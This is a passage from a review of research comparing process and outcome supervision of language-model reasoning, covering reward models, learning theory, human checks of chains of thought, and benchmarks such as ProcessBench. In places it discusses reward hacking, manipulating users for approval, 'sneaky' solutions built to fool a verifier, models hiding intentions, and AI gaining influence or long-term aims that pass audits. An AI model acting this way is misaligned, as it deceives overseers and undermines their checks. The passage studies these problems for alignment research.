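Developers may not use process supervision even if it is safer. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training, which adjusts every part of a system to improve one overall score, can almost always do better on that score. It also erodes the distinct meanings of the parts, which were the reason for having separate parts. Computer vision and language processing both started with structured systems and moved to end-to-end ones. Ought hoped that good results from process-based feedback, or transparency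 laws, might reverse the trend. Reasoning models have mostly followed the trend instead. DeepSeek-R1, for example, released in January 2025, learned largely from rewards for correct final answers.

Byrnes criticises Karnofsky's version of process supervision, in which the AI cares only about how its next proposal would look to an auditor. He expects the alignment tax to be very high for AI that can do transformative work, perhaps so high that the AI could do nothing significant. Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier about the tempering temperature of the steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell it from a thousand similar but useless proposals without redoing much of the work herself.

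Requests for information are also hard to audit. If the AI asks to buy a $225 standard on laser safety, saying it is unsure how to calculate a limit, the auditor can't see whether it really is unsure, so training will favour requests that seem likely to resolve an AI's confusion, whether or not they resolve this AI's. The auditor would also reject moves that are good for reasons nobody can follow. Byrnes gives the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

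Byrnes's estimate assumes that capable AI will plan with a model of the world and learn from trial and error, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also allows that the tax might be zero or negative for the systems of his day, so his view is consistent with OpenAI's result in mathematics, where the auditor of a ten-line solution can see all the context. The tax grows with the gap between what the AI knows and what the auditor knows. AI assistants that have read the whole project could narrow that gap, though Byrnes doubts that they would close it.

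Karnofsky does agree that the method solves its intended problem, which is that training repeatedly rewards small, unnoticed grabs for money or influence until the AI makes large ones. He still worries that an AI could acquire long-term aims of its own. Such aims might help it pass audits, because an auditor also cares about long-term consequences, and then lead it to behave dangerously in a situation not covered in training. He considers this less likely than the first problem.

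### Finding the step that went wrong

The credit-assignment argument is about learning and would hold even for a model with no opportunity to cheat. A reward model trained on outcomes has to infer which step made a solution wrong. Lightman and colleagues argue that this is hardest on difficult problems, where most solutions contain a mistake, so labeling one wrong adds little information. They believe that easier credit assignment explains why their PRM did so well.

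A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. If nine out of ten solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that a particular one is wrong provides about 0.15 bits of information, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. If its first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, learning the location provides another 3.3 bits, more than twenty times as much. For a correct solution, step labels add nothing, because both kinds of feedback imply that every step is right. Step labels should therefore help most on long problems that the model usually fails.

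However, outcome labels are much cheaper, so the practical question is whether many uninformative labels can replace a few informative ones. Results from learning theory bear on this question.

### A theorem on outcome feedback

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome feedback is no harder to learn from than step feedback, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. They consider a learner with a fixed collection of attempts at a task. Each attempt comes with its total reward, and the rewards for the single steps are missing. The learner looks for the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, uses them to fill in the missing values, and then trains with any method that needs step rewards. The theorem limits how far wrong these reconstructed rewards can be about a new policy:

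$$\left| J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi) \right| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}}) \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}_O|}}$$

- π is the policy being judged, and π_off is the policy that produced the recorded attempts.
- *J*(π) is the average true total reward of π, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *J*_r̂(π) is the average according to the reconstructed step rewards, r̂.
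- *H* is the number of steps in an attempt.
- *C*_sa measures how well the recorded attempts cover what π does. If π takes some step in some situation five times as often as π_off, then *C*_sa is at least 5.
- |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions the learner chooses from, which must include the true one.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails.
- |𝓓_O| is the number of recorded attempts.
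- The sign ≲ means "at most, apart from a constant factor".

When *H* goes from 10 to 40, *H*^(3/2) goes from about 32 to about 253, so the bound grows eightfold. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so offsetting this growth takes 64 times as many attempts. A naive analysis of outcome feedback gives a much larger increase, because it depends on how much more likely a whole attempt is under π than under π_off. If π takes every step twice as often as π_off, that ratio is 1,024 for a ten-step attempt and about a trillion for a forty-step attempt. The theorem depends instead on the ratio for single steps, which is 2 at both lengths.

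The reconstructed rewards might be too high on one step and too low on another, so that they match the recorded totals but give the wrong total when a new policy combines the steps differently. The proof has to address this. Suppose there are two ways to reach a halfway point and two ways to continue from it, and the data contains all four combinations. If all four totals are right, the rewards for both beginnings must be off by the same amount, and the rewards for both endings must be off by that amount in the other direction. The errors then cancel in any combination a new policy might choose.

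This works only if different beginnings can lead to the same situation. When a language model writes a chain of thought, the situation is usually defined as all the text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts, and *C*_sa can become enormous. This makes the guarantee weak for step feedback as well, so the theorem gives little guidance about which kind of feedback works better in practice.

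For alignment, the more important limit is that the theorem's guarantee concerns only totals, which can be right while the reward for every single step is wrong, as in the example with the halfway point. The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards are supposed to measure whether each step is correct, a check of the final answer is not such a sum. The face-mask solution gets full marks from the answer key but would lose a point in a count of its correct steps. The check does fit the assumption if the last step gets the whole reward and all the others get zero, but these "true step rewards" then contain no judgement of the reasoning. The theorem therefore bears on whether step labels are needed for good performance, not on whether people would endorse the steps.

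### Step rewards from changes in the chance of success

Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards estimated from continuations. A step can be rewarded with the chance of success after it, or with the change in that chance, called the step's advantage. If the chance was 50% before a step and is 75% after it, the advantage is 0.25. They proved that advantages can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, whichever policy writes the continuations. Rewarding steps with the chances themselves can favour a worse policy, and Jia and colleagues constructed a task in which maximising those chances loses at least a third of the maximum reward.

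Suppose that the chance of success starts at 0.3 and a model can take either of two routes:

| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum of the chances | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-looking route | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Route that ends in certain success | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Summing the chances favours the first route because it looks promising for longer. Summing the changes in those chances gives the final chance minus the starting chance, so it favours the route that succeeds. *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels estimate the chances themselves, so summing them as rewards is risky, even if they are useful for ranking solutions.

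Advantages still don't measure whether reasoning is sound. The nonsensical sentence in the face-mask solution hardly changes the chance of reaching 12, so its advantage is close to zero and the model receives no penalty for it.

### When success is more than a sum

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that under the sum assumption, the number of attempts a learner needs grows as *H*⁴ with outcome feedback, compared with a known minimum of *H*³ with step feedback. No algorithm can avoid the extra factor of *H* if it has only outcome feedback.

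They then considered tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, which is closer to a mathematical proof. In the worst case, the number of attempts a learner needs with outcome feedback doubles with each extra step. According to their bound, getting within one eighth of the best success rate takes at least 256 attempts for ten steps and about 275 billion for forty. The task is like a lock with forty switches that opens at a single setting. Someone who is told only whether the lock opened learns almost nothing from a failed attempt, but a light beside each correct switch would reveal the setting after one attempt.

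Language models are rarely in such a bad position. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 13% of its forty-step solutions without a mistake, which gives it many successes to learn from. The barrier matters for problems the model almost never solves, where Lightman and colleagues also expect the label "wrong" to be least useful.

The 2025 theorem also assumes a fixed set of attempts collected in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning the model usually generates new ones during training. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that outcome and process feedback remain almost equivalent in this setting, provided that a suitable set of attempts could cover everything the candidate policies do. They also constructed two-step tasks that don't meet this condition, where the number of attempts needed with outcome feedback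 grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward function.

A learner can also study worked solutions with ungraded steps, and Uesato and colleagues count imitating them as process supervision. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved that when a learner sees an expert's full chain of thought, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the chain's length. When the learner sees only final answers, the number may stay constant or grow with the length, at worst in proportion to it. They measured success by the final answer, so their result supports the credit-assignment argument but doesn't show whether people would endorse the reasoning.

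### Why mathematics is a favourable case

In mathematics, a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so a model that learns to get answers right must also learn to get most steps right. Outcome feedback therefore partly substitutes for process feedback. Uesato and colleagues saw signs of this in their ORM, whose predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that the ORM could recognise a correct step more easily than it could work out the answer.

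Even if process and outcome feedback give similar results on math word problems, they may not do so for an assistant or a salesman. Manipulating a user can raise the satisfaction that the user reports, so under outcome feedback a bad step can earn the reward instead of losing it.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this reasoning for a model that writes out its thoughts before giving a verdict and is rewarded only for the verdict. If the verdicts are usually right, the model can't reach them without thinking, and the outcome depends closely on which steps are valid, the thoughts must contain information about the steps' validity. The thoughts need not contain this information if the outcome depends only loosely on the steps.

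Lightman and colleagues suggest that the MATH dataset arguably exaggerates the main weakness of outcome feedback, which is that it rewards right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and that other fields may have fewer such cases. The two views are compatible. A model that reaches a right answer through nonsense has been lucky, and the same nonsense won't work reliably on harder problems, so continued training does little to reinforce it, whereas flattery keeps working for as long as users reward it.

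Mathematics also suits process supervision. A trained labeller can check a line of algebra in seconds, without knowing how a chip works or what has happened so far in a year-long project. Experiments on mathematics therefore avoid the main objections to both methods, which are that outcome supervision rewards bad conduct and that people can't judge the steps in process supervision.

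## Training comparisons in which people checked the reasoning

Most of the evidence for OpenAI's 2023 claims came from two studies. At DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues trained models in several ways on grade-school math problems and had people read the solutions. At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and far more step labels, but judged solutions only by their final answers. In later studies, people checked the reasoning of newer models, but most of these studies didn't compare training methods.

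### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

All the DeepMind systems started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and learned from about 7,100 GSM8K problems. In the most process-based version, the model learned to imitate the worked solutions that come with the dataset. They showed it what good steps look like, but nobody graded the steps it wrote. In the most outcome-based version, the model saw only five worked solutions, all in its prompt. It then trained repeatedly on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, drawn from 96 attempts at each problem.

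At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions to each of 1,319 new problems and submitted one solution per problem. Systems without a reward model took the most common final answer and picked a random solution that reached it. Annotators then read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten systems, with two people reading each solution. DeepMind had tested 91 candidate annotators and accepted 21. To pass, a candidate had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions.

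| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Trace error | Range between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Demonstrations | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Demonstrations | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Demonstrations | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
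| ORM scores, without demonstrations | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Demonstrations, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Demonstrations, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

The main result is in the first two rows, where the two systems got nearly the same number of answers right. Among the solutions with correct answers, about a fifth had a faulty step when the system learned only from final answers, compared with about a ninth when it learned from demonstrations. One faulty solution calculates that a leaking boat has taken on 1.6 litres of water, then gives the correct final answer, 16.

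The ranges in the last column are wide because the annotators often disagreed. A solution counts as faulty in the lower figure only if both annotators found an error, and in the upper figure if either did. The ranges for the first two systems overlap, but the outcome-based system does worse under both rules. With 200 solutions per system, the 8.4-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation.

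Differences further down the table are too small to interpret. The gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution in 200, and the two annotators never faulted the same solution from the system with 3.4%.

On the evaluation solutions, annotators agreed 87% of the time about whether all the steps were correct. Two people who approve nearly everything will usually agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. It was 0.915 on the training data, where most solutions had a wrong answer and the annotators had to find the first wrong step. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes with a clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution with the right answer can be subtle. They printed five randomly chosen solutions marked as having trace errors and considered one of them fine; an annotator had rejected it for a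 blank line before the answer.

### Why outcome labels did so well

Adding an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) improved the reasoning even though its training labels came only from final answers. For the model trained on demonstrations, selecting solutions with the ORM instead of by majority vote cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Annotators read only solutions with correct answers in both cases, so the ORM must have given higher scores to solutions with better steps.

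Uesato and colleagues explain this by noting that the ORM agrees more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Part of that difference could arise because early lines don't reveal later mistakes. If a solution first goes wrong on its sixth line, the first line's outcome label is "incorrect" but its step label is "correct". An ORM that rates the first line highly will therefore agree with the step label, but only because it has no information about the later mistake. This can't explain the result on the last line, where the ORM is given the whole solution. The two kinds of label differ there only if the answer is right and an earlier step is wrong, and the ORM still agreed more with the step labels.

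The ORM also worked as a source of rewards. Without demonstrations, trace error was 12.4% after training on final answers and 5.5% after training on ORM scores. Nobody had graded individual steps for either system. The ORM-trained system also got more final answers right, even though the ORM only approximates the answer key. Uesato and colleagues suggest that, unlike the key, the ORM rewards reaching the right answer for the right reasons.

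However, the experiment was a weak test of what step labels add. The PRM had only 1,560 labelled solutions, so DeepMind started it from the finished ORM and trained it a little further. The last two rows of the table therefore compare an ORM with a slightly modified ORM. Both systems had also learned from demonstrations first, and DeepMind did not train a system on PRM scores without them.

The ORM's success may not carry over fully from mathematics to other tasks. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* provides newer evidence for this. Rewarding models only for their final verdict on a piece of work made them better at locating its first wrong step, but the gains were smaller and less regular for AI agents' sequences of actions than for mathematics. On the agent tasks, the gains ranged from 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points for three models. An agent may fail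 because it never took a necessary action, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

Better reasoning also made the reward model more useful for deciding when a system should decline to answer. The model trained on demonstrations, with the PRM choosing its solutions, answered 14.1% of problems incorrectly. This fell to 2.7% when it declined the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, and to 1.5% when it declined half. The 12.7% listed beside the 2.7% in the paper's introduction is another system's error rate, although the two look like a before and after. Declining 30% of problems cut errors about fivefold for models trained on demonstrations and about threefold for the one trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a reward model's confidence is more accurate when it can rely on the steps, but they did not test this.

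The systems were also tested on pre-algebra problems from MATH, which none of them had trained on. All got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong, and neither kind of supervision had a visible advantage. Nobody measured trace error on these problems.

### OpenAI's comparison on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and compared three ways of choosing one. The PRM chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4% and a majority vote for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On one problem, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded, but the PRM still ranked a correct solution first.

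On the easiest problems, the ORM's results got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scores above the correct ones, and best-of-N then selects it. The PRM didn't show this decline. This is some evidence that step labels make a reward model harder to exploit, although choosing among existing solutions is a much weaker test of this than training a model to raise the reward model's scores.

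The PRM learned from PRM800K, in which most solutions are convincing but wrong. The ORM learned from about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, because PRM800K was skewed too heavily toward wrong solutions to train it well. Since the training sets differed and each model was the best of its kind OpenAI could build, the 5.8-point gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of step labels.

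A smaller experiment does this better. Lightman and colleagues took models pretrained with about 200 times less computing and trained three series of reward models on identical solutions, with different labels:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first mistake
- a single label per solution from the large PRM, which was "correct" only if every step passed
- a single label per solution from the answer key.

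Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set, from one solution per problem to 200. The large PRM's whole-solution labels came second and the answer key came last. The step labels and whole-solution labels both came from the large PRM, so the gap between them shows the value of knowing where the mistake is. The gap between the last two shows the harm done by grading with an answer key, which can count solutions with wrong reasoning as correct. OpenAI used a model as the judge because human labels were too expensive, so this cleaner comparison measures how well small models learn from a large PRM but doesn't directly measure how well they learn from people.

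The small experiment also helps reconcile the two studies. A little process supervision gave results similar to a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly DeepMind's situation. Step labels did better when there were as many of them as outcome labels.

The estimated 2.6-fold gain from showing labellers convincing wrong answers also comes from this set-up. The researchers also tried to simulate retraining the PRM that picks the solutions, as OpenAI had done between rounds of collecting PRM800K, but the retraining was unstable and brought no improvement.

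Lightman and colleagues checked that the results didn't depend on familiar problems by using 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics contests, published after the pretraining data was collected. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. The PRM did best in calculus, chemistry, physics and the contests. The ORM did worse than a majority vote in all three school subjects, by 11 points in calculus, and beat it overall only because of the contest problems. The chemistry and physics results extend the finding a little beyond mathematics, but only to questions with short, checkable answers.

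### What the negative alignment tax rests on

OpenAI never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the PRM's scores, so its claim of a negative alignment tax rests only on choosing among solutions from a fixed model. A developer who wants a model to reason in ways people endorse would have to train it, and DeepMind's study was the one that did this. Training on PRM scores led to 12.9% wrong answers and training on ORM scores to 12.7%, a difference of two or three problems out of 1,319, so on that evidence the tax was about zero.

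Lightman and colleagues also didn't have anyone check the steps of the solutions that their PRM selected, so they have no trace error to report alongside the 78.2%. The selected solutions may well have had better reasoning, since the PRM was trained to recognise it. But the Qwen team's comparison of three PRMs showed that final answers are a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning.

OpenAI cites the DeepMind study for the claim that process supervision makes models less likely to reach right answers through wrong reasoning. The study supports this claim for training on demonstrations compared with training on final answers, but the system with the lowest trace error was trained with an outcome reward model (ORM).

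### Whether people can follow the solutions

In July 2024, OpenAI researchers published direct evidence that a correct solution can be hard to check, which bears on the claim that process supervision makes reasoning more interpretable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although many still ended in the right answer.

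The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. Contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the model had written them before this training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from later in training, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

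Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this by also rewarding the model for convincing a much smaller one, the verifier. In a "helpful" role, the large model earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in a "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so that it learned to resist earlier tricks. In one late sneaky solution, two flatmates need enough paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps follow correctly from that number.

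By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from before training, and the model solved many more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". A year earlier, OpenAI had reported the opposite, a negative tax, for a different method.

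The results support half of OpenAI's claim about interpretability. They show that rewarding only final answers can make reasoning harder for people to check, but not that step labels prevent this, because the study didn't train a model on step labels. The method that kept solutions legible used the answer key and a small verifier, without a person endorsing any step.

The measure of legibility also has limits. The contractors had only forty-five seconds, and with ten minutes they might have coped with the longer solutions. The answer key determined which solutions counted as correct, so a contractor who rejected a right answer because of a faulty step would have been marked wrong. The finding in the paper's abstract that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions over the course of training comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, which the researchers call potentially flawed.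 The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their results.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the legibility tax might disappear if one model reasoned freely and a second turned its reasoning into an explanation for people. They prefer this partly because pressure on the chain of thought could teach a model to hide its intentions. The explanation would be easy to check, but it would not be the text in which the first model worked out the answer.

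### Expert checks of reasoning models

Many reasoning models learn mainly from final answers. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems with a definite answer. The problems were much harder than those in GSM8K. The models got 117 answers right, and the reasoning was sound for 58 of them (49.6%). None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems came with sound reasoning.

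This amounts to a trace error of about 50%, far above anything in DeepMind's table, but the standards differ. Guo and colleagues rejected solutions that guessed from a pattern without proving it. Such guessing is often tempting in competition problems, because a contestant who tests a few small cases may find the right number long before a proof. DeepMind's annotators looked for incorrect statements in short arithmetic.

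Guo and colleagues attribute the flawed solutions to outcome supervision and describe them as reward hacking. Their data fits that explanation but can't establish it, because they didn't check the same models before reinforcement learning or a similar model trained with process supervision. The models may instead be better at finding answers than at proving them.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Open Proof Corpus* that the problem varies greatly between models. They recruited 13 judges, all former Olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection, who graded 5,062 proofs from six models. On one set of problems, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got similar numbers of final answers right. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. These are finished products that differ in many ways,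 so the comparison doesn't show whether the type of supervision made the difference. It shows that a strong model can have a low trace error on hard problems, and that such models can't be identified from final answers alone.

Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 produced 109 of these. The other incorrect solutions presented a faulty argument as a proof, so they are hallucinations in OpenAI's broad sense of the term.

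Dekoninck and colleagues also had people grade the reasoning in the selected solutions, which *Let's Verify Step by Step* did not do. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then judged them to choose one. Selecting by its verdicts or scores raised the share of valid proofs from 26% to 36%, and a tournament in which it compared proofs two at a time raised the share to 47%. Best-of-N can therefore improve the reasoning as well as the final answers. However, the judge was an ordinary language model reading whole proofs, so these results do not show how much a PRM would have helped.

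### How well people judge reasoning

All of these results, and the idea of rewarding "human-endorsed" reasoning, depend on readers noticing errors. Expert judges do this well. When two of Dekoninck and colleagues' judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, this implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts 89.3% of the time.

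Other evidence suggests that models are more lenient when they give marks than when they give a yes-or-no verdict. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, human graders took off marks for circular arguments and unstated assumptions. Model graders sometimes identified a fatal error but still gave generous partial credit. At research level, even finding the error may take a specialist. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians set questions that called for full proofs and graded the answers themselves. The paper warns that one false assertion can be invisible on the surface while the steps after it look valid.

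Ordinary readers do much worse, at least outside mathematics. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one chain of thought each. Each chain led to a judgement on whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers left some chains intact and put one kind of error into each of the others.

| What the chain contained | Readers who reported an error |
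|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% |
| A missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

About a third of readers missed invented details, even with the picture and text in front of them. Readers' trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82). Confident wording such as "without doubt" cut the odds that they would report an error by about 39%, but had almost no effect on their stated trust in the system. Moral questions are a hard case because readers have their own opinions and no answer key. The participants also read quickly and without training, unlike the labellers of PRM800K. Still, if people like these supplied the feedback, a model could gain approval by sounding sure and reaching conclusions they already held.

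Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common in chains that six models had written without interference. They are particularly awkward for process supervision because a labeller who checks a solution line by line can mark a false line as wrong, but has no line to mark when a premise is omitted. The labeller has to notice that the next step doesn't follow without the premise.

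## Benchmark tests of finding the first wrong step

If reward models can detect hallucinations in reasoning, as OpenAI claimed, they should find mistakes that experts have marked. Mathematics suits this test because experts can usually agree on where a solution goes wrong. PRM developers commonly test their models on ProcessBench, which the Qwen team released in December 2024.

### How ProcessBench works

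*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems range from grade school to olympiad level, with 400 solutions to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model under test receives a problem and a solution and must identify the earliest wrong step or indicate that there is none.

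One problem asks for a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but its third step uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The two sides have opposite signs, so the solution gets cos 28° instead of cos 152°. To get credit, a model has to name the third step. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, did so after trying the rule on 30° and getting the wrong sign.

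Miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications all count as errors. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because it is debatable whether the steps after it are correct. If a step gives *x* = 2 instead of 3, the algebra after it may be valid but starts from a false value.

The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on sound ones:

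$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times a_{\text{flawed}} \times a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}}$$

A PRM that names the right step in 50% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of sound ones gets 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 / 1.4, or about 64%. The ordinary average would be 70%. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, so a model that approves everything gets 0 instead of 50. (The more common F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is a different measure.)

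A flawed solution has between five and nine steps on average, so naming the right step half the time is better than guessing. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a baseline that used only a step's position found the first error in about 19% to 23% of flawed solutions, while two small language models found it in 32% to 52%.

The experts who marked the errors had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated over olympiad problems, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers dropped a solution if no three of the five agreed, which happened about 30% of the time. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts had all agreed on only 48%. The dropped solutions probably included many of the subtlest errors,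 so a reward model's score on ProcessBench may be higher than it would be on unselected olympiad solutions.

The experts' marks also show that solutions with the right final answer contained wrong steps more often on harder benchmarks. The share with a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A step-level detector would be most useful for catching these errors.

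### PRMs against general models

Zheng and colleagues compared PRMs with critics, which are general language models prompted to check a solution step by step. These were the F1 scores in December 2024:

| Model | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
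| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The best critics beat every PRM, even on the easiest problems, and the gap was wider on the hardest ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in labels derived from sampled continuations. The PRM trained on human labels declined less. Skywork's steep decline may also be partly due to its threshold for classifying a step as wrong, which the researchers had chosen to maximize its score on GSM8K.

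The comparison doesn't show that step labels are a poor way to train a detector, because the PRMs had at most 8 billion parameters, while the good critics were much larger or had learned to reason at length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 as a critic, and training it on PRM800K's human step labels produced a PRM that scored 56.5, close to GPT-4o.

### Scores since 2024

Newer PRMs have scored higher than GPT-4o. Rahman and colleagues' ScalePRM, which learns from a language model's majority votes, scored 67.5, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o and 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K. ScalePRM is twice the size of the PRM800K model, so its labels may not explain the whole gap between the two. The effect of voting is clearer from a comparison with a second version of ScalePRM, which learned from single checks and scored 63.9. Voting also raised the score from 61.8 to 65.1 when the labeling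 model was no larger than the PRM.

Rahman and colleagues compared ScalePRM only with critics that don't reason at length before answering. QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini had already scored higher in 2024.

GPRM (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) is a generative PRM that reads the whole solution before judging any step. Its input is the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and all the later steps. It writes an analysis of whether the step is valid, fits the earlier steps, helps answer the question and is used reasonably later, and then gives a verdict. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 74.3 and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8. In a test on the smaller model before its final stage of training, removing the later steps cut the score from 72.3 to 56.3.

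Reading ahead takes little extra computation when the solution is already finished. But when a developer wants to choose between possible next steps, GPRM has to complete every candidate solution first, which increased the amount of text it processed by 72%.

GPRM does about as well on Omni-MATH (75.3) as on GSM8K (74.7), so the finding that PRMs generalise poorly to harder problems no longer holds for the best ones, at least within ProcessBench. Its lead over other PRMs is less clear. The paper reports a gain of 5.4 points over strong baselines, but GenPRM, half the size of the larger GPRM, is only 1.5 points behind it. A 72-billion-parameter PRM that the Qwen team released in January 2025 scored 78.3. As late as September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a Qwen PRM was still better overall than its new method, and attributed this to the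 large amount of step-level supervision in the Qwen model's training.

The highest score in the GPRM comparison is still o1-mini's 87.9. The comparison includes no general model newer than 2024, so it does not show how well today's frontier models would do.

### Proofs by stronger models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) is a harder test that gives a better idea of what newer models can do. It uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a model can't do well just by recognising the final answer. A step also fails if it relies on a result the solution hasn't properly justified.

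The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 37.3 at finding the first error on this test, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, which uses the same scoring method. GPT-5 scored 69.7, rising to 75.7 when it judged every step and the first one it rejected was taken as its answer. General models were again well ahead of PRMs, although the test came out a year before GPRM.

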